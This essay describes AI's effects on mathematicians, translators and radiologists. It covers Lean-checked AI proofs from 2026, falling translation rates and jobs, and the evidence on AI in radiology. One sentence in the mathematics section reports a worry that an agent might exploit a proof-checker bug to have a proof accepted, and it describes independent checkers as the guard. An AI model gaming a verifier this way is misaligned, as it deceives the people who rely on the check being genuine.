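Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take months. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer do the checking. The mathematician writes out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the mathematician writes the numbers as $2a$ and $2b$, names $a+b$ as half of their sum, and cites the rule that $2a+2b=2(a+b)$. If the mathematician names $ab$ instead, the kernel rejects the proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the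 most famous problem in maths*, calls this kind of check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

The kernel can therefore supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained against a rubric may learn to write fluent nonsense, but the kernel does not reward fluency. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 the system solved three difficult competition problems. Outsiders waited more than a year for a journal to publish its methods, according to Scientific American.

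Kernels can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that Lean users worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though he has not seen one do so without being told to. They usually guard against this by running several independently written checkers on the same proof, because the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

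Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the author has translated the question correctly. A valid proof of the wrong statement will pass, so people still have to compare the Lean statement with the theorem that mathematicians care about.

### The proofs of 2026

| Date | Question | What the proof established |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Can the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow produce infinite speeds? | Yes, under a smooth outside force |
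| 26 October | Does the logic problem 3-SAT need exponential time? | No, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false |
| 20 November | Can the Navier–Stokes equations produce infinite speeds with no outside force? | Yes |
| 20 November | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes |
| 24 November | How fast can a computer multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices? | In about $n^{2.25}$ operations, and no fewer |

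About 10,000 OpenAI agents found the first Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. According to Zinner, OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, divided its variants among groups of agents and passed promising ideas between them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Experts told Scientific American that OpenAI's final proof took a different approach, but it may still have drawn on that programme. A Cambridge-led team later took about two weeks to establish that the Lean code did not exactly match the written proof.

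Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy help from AI, released the November result on flow with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as stronger than OpenAI's result.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Researchers had assumed it in many proofs that other problems are hard. OpenAI's AI found a method that needs only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. The method could still take $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which eventually exceeds any power of $n$, so P versus NP remains open. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential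 Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

When $n$ doubles, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes 8 times as much work with the method taught in schools and about 4.8 times as much with the new exponent of 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have meant a factor of 4. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published the faster method in October and outside researchers re-proved the result. The AI-generated proof of 24 November established that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

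The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, lie on one line. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ a smooth formula that approximates it. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ of at least 2,657

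$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates this count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error there is below about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar bound for numbers so large that nobody could ever count the primes below them.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that he put its length at more than 250,000 pages. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".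 The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, but Stepanov's depends on a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find in whole numbers. To imitate multiplicity, Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ transformations for a sum of length $X$, a suggestion that Alpöge expects will astonish other mathematicians.

Other people's work also mattered. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Claude's attempt at the hypothesis in August had failed, but it produced a related result that two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined. Few people expected a proof so soon. Just before the announcement, the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus was 2035.

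Checking the proof took about a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 files in the proof compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof establishes the correct formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

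### Is solving problems only a proxy?

By then mathematicians were arguing about what such proofs are worth. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but consider solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then studied and simplified it until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can study and simplify them, and that students will lose problems from which they used to learn how to think.

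An answer without an explanation can also discourage people from looking for one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. An AI company that announces hundreds of results may have the same effect on a much larger scale.

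The Riemann proof is a better example of what concerned the medallists than anything available when they wrote. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. It also objected that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the Lean checks largely removed that doubt. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument is a proof only if people can understand it. Their definition doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming it was, and can now use them without that assumption.

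In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but objects to its ranking of motives. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. His research group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them, but language models succeeded without its insights. He writes that the group has "had to swallow the bitter lesson", and its experience is a direct example of Sutton's thesis.

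*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains blunter criticism. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at what the profession chose to reward.

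Nguyen's comparison is imperfect, because people wrote each part of the classification and could explain their own part. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof that well. People can come to understand a proof later, but the time this takes varies a great deal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis by mid-October. The simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took days to understand. Alpöge expects others to shorten the Riemann proof massively, though this had not happened when he published it.

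### Choosing questions and explaining answers

People remained useful partners to chess engines for at least 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. The corresponding job in mathematics, steering an AI towards a proof, may disappear much sooner. OpenAI's researchers were still carrying ideas between agents in September, but by October Anthropic's model had found its 3-SAT algorithm alone.

Mathematicians should keep the work of choosing questions for longer, because no proof checker's kernel can score a question and its importance may take decades to become clear. Choosing partly means predicting which problems will be fruitful, and a model could learn to do that from the history of mathematics. The rest is deciding what people want to understand, which a machine can't do for them by being more accurate. Doğan doubts that AI will get very good at proving theorems without becoming able to do more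 than that. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is a small sign that he may be right, since Claude recognized that a by-product of the attempt was worth a paper and offered to write it.

Explaining results looks less secure as paid work. Readers can report within an hour whether an explanation helped, so developers can train models to explain. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt thinks human understanding can deepen even if AI becomes superhuman at most or all of mathematics. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he imagines progress stalling even with such AI because universities and other institutions fail to adapt.

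Antieau (2026) argues in *Fast math/slow math* that mathematics cannot be "solved" any more than human experience can, and that its value lies partly in slowly coming to understand something and bringing others along. This would protect mathematics as the love of competition protects chess. But mathematicians have no comparable paying audience, and Antieau himself says that the profession exists partly to train engineers and scientists. Mathematicians also have less reason than chess players to continue for the sake of the contest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen of the problems Paul Erdős left behind, gave up on them once AI began to solve them. Universities could still pay mathematicians to choose questions and teach the answers, but would have to stop judging them mainly by the theorems they are first to prove.

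## Translators

Translators have competed with free machines since the website Babel Fish opened in 1997, whereas mathematicians have had capable machines for only a few years. Machine translation also went through every stage of the history Sutton describes, from hand-written rules to learning on a huge scale, in a field where people translate for a living.

### From grammar rules to language models

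In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Their program used six grammar rules and 250 words, and they expected to solve the rest of the problem within a few years. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding stopped. Companies such as SYSTRAN kept writing rules and dictionaries by hand for each pair of languages.

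The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought this approach could never produce good translations without human help. His example was "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that "pen" here means a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of such facts, and that nobody could supply them.

In the late 1980s an IBM group that had used statistics to recognize speech tried them on translation. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, and had a computer count which words and phrases corresponded. To translate a French sentence $f$, the program looked for the English sentence $e$ with the highest value of

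$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor comes from English text alone and measures how natural the English sentence is. The second comes from the parallel texts and measures how well the two sentences match. For *j'ai faim*, "I have hunger" might score higher on the match, but "I am hungry" is so much more common in English that it has the higher overall score.

Google Translate, launched in 2006, brought this method to the public. A year later, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google estimated $P(e)$ from up to two trillion words. The results of a crude shortcut they named "stupid backoff" approached those of the best method as the data grew.

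Google switched to neural networks for translation in 2016 and reported about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs. The transformer was designed for machine translation in 2017. Language models later learned to translate by training on general text, without being designed for it. They also handle Bar-Hillel's sentence, although nobody programmed them with the size of a playpen.

### A profession that published its training data

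Translation suits this kind of learning unusually well because every bilingual document is a worked example, pairing a text with a professional's translation of it. Developers can also score a new translation in seconds by measuring how closely it resembles a human one. This measure is crude, but developers used it to improve their systems for decades.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) directly tested how the computation used to train a language model affects translators' work. Three hundred professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 models. For each tenfold increase in training computation, translators finished about 12% faster, received better grades for their work, and earned about 16% more per minute.

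Translation is therefore the closest match between Sutton's history and a profession, although unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, translation systems still learn from what people have written. Translators supplied much of that text. Latin American Literature Today (2025) reports that about 25 years ago, developers told translators that "translation memory" programs, which store past translations and suggest them for reuse, would only assist them. The stored translations were also parallel texts, which statistical and neural systems need for training.

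### Half the rate per word

Translators in the experiment benefited from working faster because their pay per task didn't fall, but in the market, the agencies that connect clients with freelancers cut the rate. These agencies machine-translate a text and pay a translator to correct it, a service called post-editing. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times (*How AI has de-skilled translation*, 2026) that one big agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation but paid $1.50 for post-editing. Another translator reported cuts of about 50% in per-word rates for legal, financial and academic texts.

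*Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) collected answers from 176 Belgian freelancers in 2024. For English to French, agencies paid an average of €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing, though only 12 people reported each rate. Of those who did post-editing for agencies, 21% were satisfied with the income from it.

Whether a lower rate means lower pay depends on speed. Suppose a freelancer translates 400 words an hour at €0.09 a word and has 12,000 words to do each week. The agency then switches to post-editing and halves the rate.

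| | Rate per word | Words per hour | Income per hour | Hours per week | Income per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | €0.09 | 400 | €36 | 30 | €1,080 |
| Post-editing, speed doubles | €0.045 | 800 | €36 | 15 | €540 |
| Post-editing, speed rises by half | €0.045 | 600 | €27 | 20 | €540 |

If the agency cuts the rate by a share $c$, the translator has to work $1/(1-c)$ times as fast to earn the same per hour. This is 1.8 times as fast for the Belgian averages and 3.3 times for the Czech subtitler. A translator who works twice as fast also needs twice as many words to fill the week, so if clients order no more than before, there is work for only half as many translators. Hourly pay can therefore stay the same while jobs disappear, or fall while everyone stays employed.

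Many translators doubt that post-editing, done properly, is much faster than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that it was "two or three times harder than pure translation work" because he had to examine the source and the machine's version together. People with less skill can also do the work, though badly. Experienced translators are refusing it, and less experienced people are taking their place. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) traces the low status of post-editing to the assumption that the machine's text is mostly complete and only needs fixing. Post-editing is an example of Autor and Thompson's case in which a machine takes over the most expert task and leaves a less expert job.

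### Fewer jobs than expected

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The latest figures below come from the bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*, and its 2016 figures are as reported by the trade news site Slator.

| | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 68,200 | 78,300 | 73,900 |
| Median annual pay of employees | $46,120 | $57,090 | $60,170 |

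The number of jobs fell by about 6% in two years but was still higher than in 2016. Self-employed people held 32% of the jobs in 2023, according to Slator, and 28% in 2025. Those shares imply that self-employment fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. Nearly all of the decline was therefore among freelancers, who also took the rate cuts described above. The official pay figures exclude freelancers.

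Employed translators' pay rose by 30% between 2016 and 2025, slightly less than consumer prices. Their median pay went from 25% to 18% above the median for all American workers. The Financial Times also found translators losing ground, but it put their typical wages below the whole-economy average, probably because a minority of very high earners pulls that average above the median. It found that employed translators' share of all American jobs had fallen almost 20% from its peak. The number of employed translators has been stable since 2023, which suggests that much of this fall came earlier, when the pandemic had also closed courts and conferences.

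Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. They used local search interest in Google Translate to estimate how much people in each area relied on it. Where use grew by one percentage point more, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 points lower. To test whether machine translation caused the difference, they used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates differences in use that have an outside cause, and ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. In his summary of the study, Frey puts the national effect at about 28,000 fewer new jobs between 2010 and 2023.

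These 28,000 are jobs that never appeared, and most of the period was before ChatGPT. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Translators deliver work over the internet, so a company in Dallas that starts using Google Translate may drop a freelancer in Ohio or Argentina, and a comparison of local markets would count that loss in the wrong place. The national total also depends on an assumption about what would have happened without machine translation.

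Machine translation has replaced far fewer translators than its volume might suggest. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander (2026), *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* ("AI translates a trillion words a month"). If a person translates 50,000 words a month, matching that output would take 20 million full-time translators, but nobody would have paid people to do most of that work.

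*Europe's Language Services in Decline* (Volkova, 2025) reports that the revenue of European translation and interpreting companies fell by 11% between 2022 and 2024, while their staff fell by only 5%. The figures exclude sole traders and companies in Germany and Austria. In China, the translation industry's output fell in 2025 while the number of people working in it grew by 0.9%, according to Peng Tianyang, dean of a translation school in Beijing. But the official output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the lost revenue may have moved to them.

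The freelance market has shrunk more. Online marketplaces advertised almost 50% fewer translation projects two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times. *AI and Jobs* (2023) had already found that translators on one platform were accepting 9% fewer jobs.

Beginners are especially affected because machines now translate the simple texts they used to learn on. A feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu describes clients who accept only translators with years of experience, which newcomers have no way to get. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) found that almost half of the 48 translators who could supervise trainees had become less willing or unwilling to do so because of AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were considering it. Canada's government, a major employer of translators, plans to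 cut a quarter of its Translation Bureau's staff by 2030.

### Books, courts, conversations and small languages

**Literary translation** depends on quality and preference. A novel has many acceptable translations, and a machine can get every sentence right and still lose the narrator's voice. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)*, an early study of Google's neural system, found that the system reduced standardized freelance work more than creative work. Peng says no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. But publishers don't need literary quality for every book, and the Dutch publisher VBK has used AI to translate commercial fiction. A preference for human translators will probably protect poetry and prize-winning novels for longer than thrillers, whose readers may hardly notice who translated them.

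For certified legal and medical documents, the main obstacle to automation is liability. A court or immigration office wants a named person to answer for the translation, however good the machine is. *AI Takes the Easy Translation Jobs* (Gray, 2026) reports that demand for certified translation has held up, but the figures come from Protranslate, a company that sells translations. Quality also matters, because fluent text makes a wrong dose or a missing "not" harder to spot. In 2024 the US health department required a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts. Such rules keep translators involved but don't protect their old rates, because reviewing is a form of post-editing.

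Interpreters have to cope with poor sound, interruptions and speakers who change their minds mid-sentence, and listeners can't go back and check. Quality is therefore the main obstacle for machines in live interpreting, though liability matters in court, where most American states require certified interpreters. Machines are already good enough for some events. The Huxiu feature puts the loss of interpreting orders in China at 20% or more, partly because organizers of small and medium-sized events use AI subtitles. The most successful interpreter in the feature specializes in medicine and charges up to 8,000 yuan a day, compared with 3,500 in 2017. AI has not replaced the interpreters at the American company LanguageLine, but in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) they say their workloads have become heavier and their schedules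 erratic. Demand for sign language interpreters is growing because more deaf people use video calls with an interpreter.

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have too little text for machines to learn from, and Google Translate covers nearly 250. The lack of data is a smaller obstacle than it was under the statistical method, which needed texts paired with their translations. In 2022 Google added 24 languages using only untranslated text in each one and what its model had learned from other languages. The lack of data also does little to protect translators' careers, because languages with little text often have few paying clients, while translators between English and French have plenty of clients but compete with the strongest machines.

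### "It still hasn't happened"

Translators and their supporters have often argued that their work was safe. The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *AI won't replace human translators yet. Here are 3 reasons why* said that the best translation technology was "still by far the human brain". This was true of difficult texts at the time. The article's first reason was that language is subjective while AI excels at objective tasks. That has failed as a prediction, because a network can learn from examples which translations people accept. The same article claimed that AI already beat people consistently at driving and at diagnosing cancer. It noted the machines' faults in translation but overlooked them elsewhere, a pattern Levie compares to Gell-Mann amnesia.

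In 2023 Marc Eybert-Guillon, the founder of a translation company, said in Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* that translators had been "in danger" for ten years and "it still hasn't happened". Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (April 2023) found that the number of vacancies had held steady, and a year later Michigan Public (2024) reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". They were right about the number of jobs up to then. But the same reasoning would have reassured a bank teller in 2010, before teller jobs declined, and counts of jobs or vacancies don't measure falling rates of pay.

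The Slow Boring article gave two reasons why translators had survived. The first was that errors in law and medicine are expensive. That reason still holds, though increasingly because somebody has to take responsibility for the translation. The second was the growth of services in which a person checks a machine's draft for about 40% less than the usual price. These services preserved jobs but also lowered translators' pay.

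Official forecasters were also too confident. In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 jobs and expected 80,300 by 2026, but by 2025 the total was 8% below that forecast. The bureau now expects 2% growth by 2035 because, it says, computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. But clients may accept machine translation before it matches human work. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the unedited machine translation.

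## Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Rich Sutton shared the stage with Hinton and that nobody on stage objected.

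Gans separates Hinton's prediction that machines would read scans without human help from his advice. Hinton was well qualified to make a prediction about that task, but his advice was about a job, so it also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and who is liable for their mistakes.

### The profession since 2016

A doctor who ignored the advice and started specializing in 2016 would have finished around 2022 and found plenty of work. The American figures below come from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

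| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | Up about 12% from 2010 to 2022, to 38,306 |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 in 2010, 11.5 in 2022 |
| Training positions | Up about 33% from 2010 to 2025, to 1,449 |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |
| Caseload | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |

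The number of radiologists has grown only slightly faster than the population, so much of the extra demand has led to higher pay and longer waits. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts their average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015, while consumer prices rose by a little over a third.

A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other work because of Hinton's forecast. But radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties, so other applicants probably took their places.

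The Harvard economist David Cutler argued in April 2026 that Americans were using less imaging and that this had eased the shortage of radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*. His evidence included a study that showed flat or falling use between 2010 and 2016. Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, reports a reply from researchers at the Neiman Institute. They point out that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, changed how it counted scans during those years, and that Medicare patients have had many more CT and MRI scans since. The institute has close ties to the profession, which give it an interest in the answer, but its data are newer.

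A shortage of radiologists doesn't guarantee that hospitals will hire them. Britain has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 12.8 in the OECD's rich countries, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Yet some British radiology departments have frozen recruitment. In *RCR calls for urgent government intervention on recruitment freezes*, the Royal College of Radiologists asks a health minister to address the problem.

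### How much of the job is reading scans?

In 2012, researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that the radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. AI products help with some parts of the job much more than others.

| Part of the job | What AI products do |
|---|---|
| Reviewing requests and choosing how to scan | Little so far |
| Producing the image | Some products shorten scans or clean up the picture |
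| Deciding what to read first | Triage products move suspected emergencies up the list |
| Looking for abnormalities | Hundreds of products, most of which look for one finding in one type of image |
| Writing the report | Some products draft reports or write the conclusions |
| Advising other doctors, talking to patients, performing procedures | Almost nothing |

The 36% figure probably understates how exposed many radiologists are to automation. One of Mousa's readers objects that many now work remotely, reading images all day and hardly speaking to a patient. The profession has also become more specialized. In 2008, a third of American radiologists did no interventional work, such as guiding a needle or catheter with live images. By 2023, half did none, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).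 Jeff Chang, who worked nights in emergency radiology before he co-founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 studies a shift. Hinton's picture of the job fits radiologists like Chang fairly well.

Even for reading scans, the many AI products available have limited coverage. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. Mousa reports that about 60% of radiology models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Few deal with the spine or the thyroid. A radiologist who wanted help with a whole day's work would have to switch between dozens of products.

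Newer research models are much broader. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) describes RADAR, which was trained on about 400,000 abdominal CT scans and scores 146 findings at once.

### Accuracy at a new hospital

Developers usually test a product on stored scans for which experts agree on the diagnosis. They often leave out blurred images and ambiguous cases, so the test is easier than routine hospital work. Mousa found that 38% of the models from 2024 with a published number of test sites were tested at only one hospital. On scans from other hospitals, accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points because the scanners, the patients and the way staff record diagnoses differ. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. More varied training data should reduce such errors,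 so the errors are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

A product can also do well in tests and then fail to help doctors. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which radiologists found more cancers with it. In 2001 Medicare began paying an extra $7 for each mammogram read with the software, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

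An experiment from 2004 suggests one reason for the failure. Specialists who read mammograms with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same images without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, so the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

### The Swedish screening trial

Newer software did much better in MASAI, a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. For half the women, an AI system first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

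The researchers mainly compared interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. These include cancers that screening missed, so the measure reflects the women's health outcomes, not just whether experts agreed with the AI. The results below come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

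| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | | 29% more |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | 44% less |

The difference in interval cancers amounts to about 11 women, and the researchers conclude only that screening with AI was no worse on this measure. Some of the additional cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The result is still impressive, because radiologists spent far less time on the AI group.

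Since a radiologist still read every mammogram, the design could save at most about half of the readings, and it came close to that. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop. To save as much work, they would have to let the AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which the trial didn't test.

In *AI Reads First*, the physician Robin Blackstone (2026) cites the Swedish trial's results to argue against two radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork and leave the reading to them. She replies that paperwork has never missed a cancer. The trial supports her view that AI should have a role in the reading, but not her view of how large that role should be.

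### General models and hard cases

The software in these trials does one job, so a better test of the bitter lesson is whether general models not designed for radiology can read scans. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has been testing them on difficult cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 cases, qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported 51% for Google's new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

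In July 2026 the lab released a 200-case version that also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is always fully confident and right in 60% of cases therefore gets 20% of the points, while one that answers half the cases correctly and declines the rest gets 50%. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

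Models that made confident mistakes lost much of what they had gained from correct answers. Training that rewards caution can probably fix some of this overconfidence. Until then, it is a serious obstacle to using AI alone, because a hospital has to know which scans to pass to a person.

Erickson and Salehi (2026), at the Mayo Clinic, tested five openly available models on seven radiology tasks in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*. They concluded that hospitals need to calibrate such models' confidence locally, so that when a model gives a 90% chance of a finding, about 90% of those patients have it. On written reports, a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did nearly as well as models with about 30 billion, but it did clearly worse on images. The larger models' advantage is roughly what Sutton would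 expect, though the models differed in more than size.

Radiologists who work with AI have to check its suggestions, which takes time. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage products can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true alarms from the false ones.

### Licences, liability and payment

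The FDA distinguishes between products that assist a doctor and products that work alone. The maker of an assistive product must show that the product performs as well as one already on the market. The maker of an autonomous product must also show that it will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease. It needs two photographs of the eye, and if they aren't sharp enough, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. A company that retrains its model needs new approval, so hospitals tend to use older models than researchers do.

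Liability is a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. Many policies now cover a diagnosis only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it, and the insurer Berkley offers an exclusion called "Absolute AI". The company behind IDx-DR promises to compensate clinics for the program's errors if the clinics follow the instructions. Other developers could do the same, but they would need to be confident about their programs' error rates.

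Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a reading only if a licensed doctor makes the final one. A hospital that let AI read these patients' scans alone would save on radiologists but lose the fee. But payment can also encourage automation, and the extra $7 for mammograms helped to spread software that did little good. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarizes an industry report that found payment still determines which imaging AI becomes widespread. The report also found that hospitals buy AI to cope with the shortage of radiologists, not to replace them.

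Some AI companies are creating jobs for radiologists. Harrison.ai, for example, supports a new remote-reading business that is hiring them, according to The Imaging Wire's *Top Stories*.

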